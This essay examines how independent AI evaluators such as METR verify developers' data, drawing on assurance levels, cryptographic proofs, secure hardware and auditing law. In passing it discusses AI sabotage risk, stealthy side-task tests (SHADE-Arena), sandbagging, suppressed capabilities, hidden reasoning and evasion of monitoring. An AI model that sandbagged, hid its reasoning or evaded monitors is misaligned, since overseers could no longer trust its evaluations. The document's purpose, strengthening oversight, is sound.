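METR has also reviewed arguments that Anthropic wrote about its own models. The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. These reviews are mostly what Buck calls evidence analysis.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. Some of the answers revealed faults in Anthropic's data. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor because Anthropic had also done a basic human check of the unscanned environments.

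Anthropic also admitted to problems with the methods in its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model probably performs worse on that test than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR learned of both faults from Anthropic's answers and did not rerun anything itself.

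Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Two initially said the model already met that threshold, and three said it was likely to within three months. Anthropic followed up with those five and said that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

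In its March review, METR called Anthropic's summary somewhat overstated but wrongly accepted that all five had changed their answers. During a later review of the same evidence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposed a more accurate summary, in which one person hadn't directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50%. METR therefore missed an error in the data Anthropic supplied for the March review, and learned of it in the later one because Anthropic disclosed it.

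METR did check the survey questions, which Anthropic gave it, and found larger problems than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% would have given the same answer. Anthropic also told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model belonged in a stricter safety tier, and it followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

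METR decided that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim anyway, because of its own evaluations and because the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating research. METR published two versions of the review, one of Anthropic's text as it stood and one that accounted for expected corrections, and recommended the first to readers. If METR had published only the second, the miscounted answer would have been much harder to notice.

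### The four AI Assurance Levels

METR's engagements differ so much that a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently evaluated." Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly to address this problem. Each level comes with a statement of what the auditor assumes and what the audit could miss.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
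|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Company statements are largely true | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | The sampled areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
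| AAL-3, high | Monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; material misrepresentations; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Very little, beyond the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

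Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and the last two dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on API access, written statements and a limited amount of other non-public information. The biggest change comes at AAL-2, where auditors use the company's documents as a guide but draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, and interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice. They also develop a statistical signature of the model they test and check it against the deployed model, which would catch some mismatches that an ordinary evaluator misses.

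AAL-3 would add years of continuous oversight and the authority to examine anything in the company. Even then, Brundage and colleagues write, readers who think the company would take every chance to deceive shouldn't rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for those readers and uses methods borrowed from arms control: unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams, and physical tests of computer chips for tampering.

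Brundage and colleagues, who included three METR staff, called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" and wrote that some very recent assessments had reached it. The Codex-Max evaluation fits their description closely. It lasted two weeks, used an API and several checkpoints, and relied on unverified written assurances. According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 audit can't detect any intentional concealment, so it offers no protection if the assurance about suppressed capabilities is false. The Sol evaluation also looks like AAL-1. OpenAI gave METR the "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning, but METR's own measurement wasn't usable.

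The Frontier Risk Report and METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic came after Brundage and colleagues published the scale, and they are harder to place on it. The Frontier Risk Report had some features of AAL-2, because it looked at whole companies, drew on records of past incidents and, at Anthropic, tested the monitoring directly. But METR took important statements about training on trust and had one researcher inside one of the four companies, so the report is probably best described as AAL-1 with some additions. For the 2026 Anthropic reviews, METR received unredacted safety arguments, which is AAL-2 access, but it didn't reproduce Anthropic's evaluations, which is a central part of AAL-2 work. A review can therefore have good access to documents and still depend heavily on the company for its facts.

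### What published guidance asks for

The industry's own guidance mostly covers how to run and describe tests properly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments may help confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. It describes its members' practices for arranging these assessments "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to the developer. Following its advice on settings and repeat tests would catch many honest measurement errors, but repeating a test doesn't reveal whether a statement about training was true.

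OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists five things that assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the methods used to bring out its capabilities, the resources available, and the checks performed to validate the results. These disclosures would help readers spot several of the errors that distort test scores. The list has no separate entry for developer statements that the evaluator accepted without checking. METR's table for Codex-Max was more informative on this point because readers could see which claims the conclusion depended on.

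Governments have also started to publish guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that readers can assess the quality and limits of an evaluation and other evaluators can replicate it where feasible. For Codex-Max, another group could run similar tasks on the released model, but it couldn't reproduce the confidential information that OpenAI gave METR about its forecast.

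### Why companies limit access, and how METR defends its pilots

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some data from outsiders. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to see much more, accept that access can lead to leaks, theft or sabotage. Privacy law restricts some datasets, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several developers might also reveal one company's secrets to another.

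METR was able to check Anthropic's reasons for redacting five passages from the public version of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic redacted four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and agreed that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It found that one of the four intellectual property passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that part of another passage could have been published with little harm.

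These are mostly reasons for not publishing information, and they are weaker as reasons for withholding it from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies planning a merger already let selected outsiders study sensitive records in "clean rooms", isolated environments from which information can't easily leak. They also propose that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company (an "adverse inference"). Readers of the Frontier Risk Report could not have done this if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, because companies could leave silently.

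METR's defence is that these are pilots. It says that OpenAI reviewed the Codex-Max and Sol reports for confidential information and that no conclusions changed as a result. It argues that evaluators and companies can work out procedures more easily without formal oversight. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it model access and free usage. It also evaluates some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, with no involvement from the developer, which prevents the developer from influencing the evaluation but also means the developer doesn't answer METR's questions.

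The terms have improved in some ways. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the final publication and received only a courtesy draft a week beforehand. But Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 reviews altogether, and OpenAI kept its right to block some conclusions about Sol. METR says it wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions. It also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

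## Can technical proofs replace trust in the supplier?

Technical proofs can replace some of the trust in the supplier, and considerably more than they could two years ago. Researchers have built tools that can show whether someone swapped a model, changed the test questions or misreported a score. An evaluator using them wouldn't need to take a company's word that the model being tested is the one on sale. But the tools only protect data from a certain moment onwards. If the data was already false or incomplete by then, the proof will still be valid but won't correct it.

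### Commitments

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs the file containing a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The developer publishes this string before testing starts. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the developer later hands over a different file, anyone with that file can detect the substitution by computing its hash and comparing it with the published string. The same method works for a set of test questions or a log.

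The developer has to commit to its model's weights before it sees the test questions, because otherwise it could adjust the model to suit them. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first decides what to measure and which results are acceptable, then the developer commits to its weights, and only after that does the auditor choose the test items. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a related scheme for benchmark scores that keeps the records on a blockchain. Its pilot study found that AI models used as judges changed some of their scores when they were no longer judging blind.

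A fingerprint, or hash, of a model's weights is only useful to someone who has another to compare it with. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, so anyone could download them and compute the hash. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its leading models, so an evaluator using the API couldn't check a fingerprint or see which model produced the answers. Statistical tests can suggest that an API is serving a different model, but they need a trusted reference. To confirm that the fingerprinted model produced the answers, the evaluator needs either secure hardware or a mathematical proof.

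### Running the test in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read or change what is running inside. The chip can also sign a record of the software it loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a test in which the developer never reveals its weights and the auditor never reveals its questions to the developer. It works as follows:

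1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The secure environment starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both, which the developer and the auditor check.
3. The developer encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The environment runs the test and produces one overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the environment publishes this statement in a public log.
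5. When the model goes into use, it runs in another secure environment, which compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Users receive a signed statement with each reply.

The signed statement proves that this model got this result on this test. It would also catch some honest mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues mention mixing up audit results and deploying the wrong version of a model.

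Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. According to the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on similar processors without it and $0.12 on a GPU, so the full method cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper reports the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure seems to leave out the secure environment.

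Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, while the uncompressed model on a GPU got 58.9%. Their design allows a developer to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. This could be a serious problem in a test of dangerous capabilities, because the audited model may be less capable than the one people use.

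Secure GPUs have since removed much of the slowdown. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted connection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing. Large models also need several GPUs, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of secure multi-GPU support as the main limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a setup that also encrypts the traffic between GPUs.

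According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud already has a service that runs a language model in a secure environment and publishes the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. An evaluator could build on such a service, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial" and suggests building verification tools for auditors.

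### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job without special hardware. The developer runs extra calculations to produce a proof that a given answer came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. A developer that used different weights would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied cryptographic proofs to whole evaluations. Their system translates the model into a long list of equations, runs the model on the test set, produces a proof for each answer, and bundles the proofs with the score. A user can later pick any reply and challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same weights.

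Challenges are cheaper than proving everything, but they work well only against frequent cheating. If a developer swapped the model for a share *s* of its replies and users challenged *k* replies at random, the chance of catching at least one swap would be

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

With 60 challenges, users would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that swapped 5% of its replies, but only a 6% chance if it swapped one in a thousand.

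In 2024 the method was far too slow for large models. The largest language model South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters, and proving one token of its output took 46 minutes. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that on a machine with 64 GB of memory, the same toolkit couldn't handle layers more than 512 numbers wide. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, handled much larger models, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) times it on one with 7 billion parameters. But *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, and calls such methods impractical.

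Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners built FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other system, from the company MoonMath.ai.

| System and source of the figures | Model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
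|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 (South and colleagues) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM, 2024 (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | Llama-2, 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run of the model | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable, 2026 (Solberg) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 (Help Net Security) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over many requests | 17 seconds |

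These systems ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough. Some recent systems are slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that for only 16 tokens, DeepProve took 104 seconds with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds with a larger one, running on ordinary processors.

Producing a proof still takes much more computing time than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens, and FlashProve uses about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time. That may be acceptable for a short test. Solberg puts the price of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so proofs for a thousand questions of that length would cost $64.

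Proving an AI agent's test results is much harder. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would need more than three days to prove a single attempt by Codex-Max that used METR's full allowance of 32 million tokens. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and a long coding task needs far more. A proof that the model wrote certain code also doesn't show that the code passed its tests. South and colleagues point out that proving the code's score while keeping the code private would also require a proof of how the code ran.

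The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. AI models usually calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems use a version of the model that works in whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, which suggests the differences often don't matter much. But if an evaluator tested the whole-number version and customers got the ordinary one, the proof wouldn't cover the model customers used.

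Ticong reports an example of the mismatch in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies generated in the ordinary way with the whole-number model's top choice at each position. No reply matched at every position, although nobody had swapped the model. FlashProve has an optional, looser check that tolerates such differences but gives less assurance. By default, each proof covers only one token.

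Sable proves complete replies, including any random choice of words, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes much less computation. It commits to a record of the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens selected parts for checking, which also reveals some of the weights.

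Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and, according to Ticong, hasn't announced any plan to use it in its commercial Claude services. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged the leading companies to pilot the methods needed for AAL-3 and later AAL-4. FlashProve is a step toward those methods, but nobody has yet used it to audit a frontier model.

### Proving what a model learned from

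Evaluators also want to know what happened during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of the data it used. The developer gives the verifier its training data, code and saved checkpoints.

Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. The developer must also derive both from a "seed", which it makes by hashing every item in the dataset and combining the hashes with a small random number of its own. Changing one item would change the whole order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

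The verifier then checks whether the checkpoints fit the claimed order, using the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of an item = average loss on unseen text − loss on that item,

where "loss" is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Memorisation should be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the item, and then fade. If the pattern looks wrong, the verifier can repeat that stretch of training and compare the resulting weights.

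Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Checking 1% of the data would take only about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches of training. But the method relies on statistical checks and proves nothing with certainty. It can miss small amounts of undisclosed data, and the verifier has to see the developer's confidential data and weights.

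It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. This gap is serious because METR wanted to know whether training had put pressure on Codex-Max to hide its reasoning, and that pressure is most likely to arise during reinforcement learning.

A full cryptographic proof of training would be stronger, but it is far too slow. According to Liang and colleagues, a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step for an older image-recognition network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months. Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how well the finished model does on the auditor's questions, not how it was trained. Proving the parts of the calculation they covered took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model.

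Even a perfect proof of training wouldn't show that the data was good. *ZKPROV* (2025) notes that earlier systems assumed the developer was allowed to use its data and didn't guarantee that the data came from an approved source. ZKPROV aims to provide that guarantee, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties its proofs to the data's origin. In both cases, someone still has to decide which sources to approve.

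### Where a false statement can still get in

Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that can solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks. On 1 March it publishes the hash of a new model and states that this is its most capable version and that it hasn't suppressed the model's hacking skills. On 3 March the auditor and a regulator agree on 400 tasks and publish their hash. On 5 March the secure hardware runs the test. The model solves 180 tasks, or 45%, and the chip signs a statement that links this score to both hashes. The model goes on sale in April, and customers' software checks every reply against the public log.

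If the developer had suppressed the model's hacking skills, the sentence published next to the hash on 1 March would have been false. The hash, the 45% score and every later signature would still be correct. Customers would have solid evidence that they were using the model that scored 45%, but they couldn't tell whether the score reflected what the developer could make that model do. If the developer restored those skills and sold the result as the audited model, the hash would no longer match. If it used the restored version only inside the company, nobody outside would have anything to compare.

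An honest error could occur on 3 March. If 50 of the 400 tasks were broken and rejected correct answers, the model would have solved 180 of the 350 working tasks, or 51%, and the developer should have taken the extra precautions. The score in the signed statement would still be 45%. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of a score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

Something similar nearly happened to METR when OpenAI warned it of a possible bug in a Codex-Max checkpoint. METR could have used a commitment and a signed test run to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had tested that checkpoint, whether or not the checkpoint had the bug.

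A company could publish a hash of its list of safety incidents every week, so that anyone who checked the list against the hash could detect a later deletion. But the hash would still match if the list was incomplete from the start because an employee never entered an incident or the monitoring missed it.

METR would also still have needed most of OpenAI's assurances about Codex-Max. A proof could have confirmed which model was answering, but not what OpenAI's staff knew, what they had shared or how closely they oversaw the model. Researchers have found that a supplier can tailor what an auditor sees. Choi and colleagues note that a model's capabilities can stay hidden from an auditor who can only examine its answers, and proving the answers are genuine doesn't change that.

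### Who vouches for the hardware, the questions and the logs

Secure hardware relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip, because the manufacturer's key signs the results. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the manufacturer was Amazon's cloud business. They cite several attacks on secure hardware and suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. But the developer's weights and the auditor's questions would then be only as safe as the least secure chip. The manufacturer also may not be neutral. *AI Security Priorities* says that Amazon is working with Anthropic on secure systems for running its models, so if Amazon's hardware signed an audit of Anthropic, a business partner would be vouching for the result.

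Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker but still require trust in the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. The fast program that most people would use to check replies has no such proof, although it agreed with a slower, proven version on every test. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, and that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check. An evaluator that used FlashProve to check Anthropic would want somebody outside Anthropic to do that reading.

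In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and the regulator vouch for the test questions. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Outsiders found many of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because those tasks were public. A hash can show that two models faced the same secret questions, but people relying on the results would have to trust the auditor and the regulator that the questions were sound.

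Logs have the weakest support. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. Six years later, *AI Security Priorities* still lists secure logging as one of the problems shared by organisations that use secure hardware. Better tools would stop people from editing a log, but a developer's engineers normally decide which events the software records. Unless someone independent checks those choices, anyone relying on the log has to take the developer's word that it is complete.

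## Who is best placed to check the data?

Even with technical proofs, people still have to find broken test items, confirm that the evaluator received the right model, and compare the company's statements about training with its records. The main candidates for this work are the developer, the evaluator, the benchmark maker and a government body.

The developer knows the most because it holds the training records and incident logs, and its staff could answer in an afternoon a question that would take an outsider weeks. METR apparently learned of the possible bug in a Codex-Max checkpoint only because OpenAI told it. But the developer usually wants a particular result, and nobody can count on it to expose its own lies.

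The evaluator has less at stake in the result and can see how each piece of data affects the conclusion. METR found its seven problematic tasks by reading the model's failed runs, which the person who wrote a task may never see. An evaluator that works with several developers can also notice when one company's figures look odd compared with the others'.

When a benchmark maker fixes an error, everyone who uses the benchmark gets the correction, as happened when Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath. If ten evaluators each repaired their own copy, they would duplicate the work and their scores would no longer be comparable. But a benchmark maker is checking its own work, and the unanswered report of faults in SWE-bench Pro suggests that it loses little if the errors stay.

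A government body with the right legal powers can demand records that a company would not show a private evaluator, and its staff can hold clearances for secret information about weapons. Its main weakness is staffing, because governments hire slowly and the relevant experts are scarce.

### The cheapest cost avoider

A well-known method in legal scholarship for choosing between candidates like these comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005) calls Calabresi's book the most important in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for harm. Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so preventing an accident is worthwhile only if prevention costs less than the expected harm.

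The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, a short explainer from an American lawyers' group, describes the "cheapest cost avoider" idea: in some situations, whoever can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should pay to prevent it. Calabresi was writing about who should bear the cost of accidents, but the same reasoning can help decide who should have a duty to check data.

### An invented example

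The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an evaluation's data is wrong, and that an undetected error would cost $50 million, perhaps because the developer releases a model that helps criminals break into banks. The expected loss is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million.

The developer can check the data for $0.2 million, cutting the chance of an error from 10% to 4%. The evaluator can check it for $1 million and catch 80% of the errors that remain.

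| Who checks | Cost of checking | Chance that an error gets through | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Developer only | $0.2m | 4% | $2.0m | $2.2m |
| Evaluator only | $1.0m | 2% | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Both | $1.2m | 0.8% | $0.4m | $1.6m |

The developer's check prevents $15 of expected loss for each dollar spent, while the evaluator's prevents $4. But if only one of them could check, it should be the evaluator, because the extra errors it catches would cost more than the extra spending on its check. The total cost of checking and expected losses is lowest when both check.

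Who should check the data depends on how much is at stake. Adding the evaluator's check to the developer's is worthwhile only if an undetected error would cost more than about $31 million. For a customer service chatbot, the developer's own check might well be enough. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, $50 million is probably far too low, and spending much more on checking would make sense.

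The example also shows why a developer might skip a check that is clearly worth doing. The check avoids $3 million in expected losses, but most of those losses would fall on other people. A developer that expected to bear less than about 7% of them would save money by not checking. Either a duty to check or a larger share of the losses would lead it to check. The case for making the developer bear the losses raises separate questions about recovery.

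If the error is deliberate, the developer's check is worth nothing, because the developer already knows the data is wrong. The total with only the developer checking rises to $5.2 million, which is more than with no check. The evaluator's check still pays for itself if it catches more than 20% of deliberate errors. An AAL-1 audit wouldn't reach even that rate, because it can't detect intentional concealment. An AAL-2 audit might, but it would cost at least as much as the evaluator's check in this example.

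Coleman has a more basic objection to Calabresi's approach. He argues that Calabresi changed the question from whether one person should compensate another to what society should do about accidents in general, and that this treats costs as the most important thing about an accident. One could just as well say the most important thing is that somebody did wrong or violated a right. Coleman also thinks the book is weakest on what role fairness should play.

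The objection is strongest in cases of deceit. If a developer lies about its training and a customer could have discovered the lie more easily than anyone else, the cheapest-avoider principle seems to put the burden on the customer, which is hard to accept. The principle can still be useful, though, because deciding who should look for errors is different from deciding who is to blame for them.

### When both checks miss the same errors

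The $1.6 million total assumes that the two checks are independent, so that the evaluator catches 80% of errors whether or not the developer has already looked. This is optimistic, because the developer will tend to catch the easy errors and leave harder ones for the evaluator.

In the worst case, the evaluator would catch every error that the developer catches. Out of 1,000 evaluations, 100 would have wrong data. The evaluator would catch 80 of these, including all 60 that the developer catches, so 20 would get through rather than 8. The total cost of having both checks would be $2.2 million, which is more than the evaluator's check costs alone.

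If the developer and the evaluator are instead good at finding different errors, they could catch all 100 between them, and the total would fall to $1.2 million. A developer can easily see that it has connected an evaluator to the wrong checkpoint, while an evaluator who reads transcripts is more likely to notice an unfair task. So it makes sense to give the two parties different things to check.

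Checks are less independent when both parties use the same evidence, as when METR compared its Codex-Max result with OpenAI's own scores. Two reviewers who use the same AI model to look for broken test items will probably miss many of the same faults.

People also work less hard when they think somebody else will catch their mistakes. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch (2010) studied lawyers, bankers and accountants who work on the same business deal. He found that earlier theories had assumed either a single professional or several who could each prevent fraud alone. In practice, these professionals depend on each other, and dividing the work between them can leave gaps. He suggests reforms that would require them to cooperate. For AI evaluations, a written list of who checks what would be an easy first step.

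### Gatekeepers

An evaluator might also be able to stop a developer from acting on bad data. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit but could have prevented. He calls this "gatekeeper liability" when private parties can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The usual example is an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts.

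A gatekeeper can prevent wrongdoing only if the wrongdoer needs its cooperation. A public company in the United States needs an auditor's report to meet its legal obligations, so an auditor's refusal is a serious problem for it. OpenAI didn't need METR's approval to release Codex-Max, and it had to approve METR's report before publication. A private evaluator in that position may embarrass the company by refusing to endorse a claim, but it can't stop the release.

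A government or a large customer has more power. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because US officials asked it to. An insurer that refused to cover a model without a satisfactory audit would also be a kind of gatekeeper, giving the developer a reason to let the auditor see more.

Evaluators without the power to block a release could still report what they find. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, based on rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to tell regulators when they suspected a client of wrongdoing, but wouldn't have to do anything more to stop it. This duty would add to existing gatekeeper liability.

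This would suit AI evaluators fairly well, because an evaluator often has good reason to suspect a problem but lacks the access to prove it. But the law would have to override any contract that let the developer keep the evaluator's findings secret. Companies might also share less with an evaluator who had to report them.

### How financial auditing divides the work

Financial auditing gives management and the auditor separate duties over the same data. *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, which sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States, makes management responsible for preparing the accounts and the auditor responsible for giving an opinion on them.

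Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially untrue statement and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also certify that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud involving management.

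Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, an auditor who uses information produced by the company being audited should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. For example, if a company provides a list of its sales, the auditor might test accuracy by picking entries from the list and looking for the matching shipping documents. To test completeness, the auditor would start with shipping documents and check that each sale appears on the list.

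A newer rule covers data that a company receives from someone else and passes on to its auditor electronically, such as a bank statement. The auditor should find out where the data came from and test whether the company changed it, or test the company's controls over it. According to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from the Wisconsin Institute of CPAs (WICPA), the rule applies to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025. An AI developer that forwarded a contractor's test results to an evaluator would be in much the same position as a company passing on a bank statement.

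AS 1105 also says that the auditor can't judge whether a control works just by asking the company's staff. At the end of an audit, management (normally the chief executive and chief financial officer) signs a letter confirming what it has told the auditor, for example that there are no secret side agreements. AS 2805, the standard on these letters, says they are "not a substitute" for the auditor's own tests. The auditor can't give a clean opinion if management refuses to sign, or if it signs but prevents a test that the auditor considers necessary on an important matter.

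Under similar rules, METR couldn't have relied on written assurances from OpenAI to settle the question of suppressed capabilities, even if it told readers, as it did, that it hadn't verified them. It would have had to examine training records or test the controls over them. If OpenAI had refused to allow this, METR couldn't have given an unqualified conclusion.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

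The basic division of duties in financial auditing also works well for AI. An AI developer, like a company's management, creates most of the records and can correct them easily. An outsider has to test them because the developer has an interest in the result. The way AS 1105 ranks evidence also makes sense for AI. It ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence received through someone else.

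Testing a company's controls could be especially useful. An evaluator can't read every log a large AI company produces, but it can test whether the logging works. For example, it could have an agent do something forbidden in a safe environment and check whether the incident appears in the company's records. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring was a test of this general kind.

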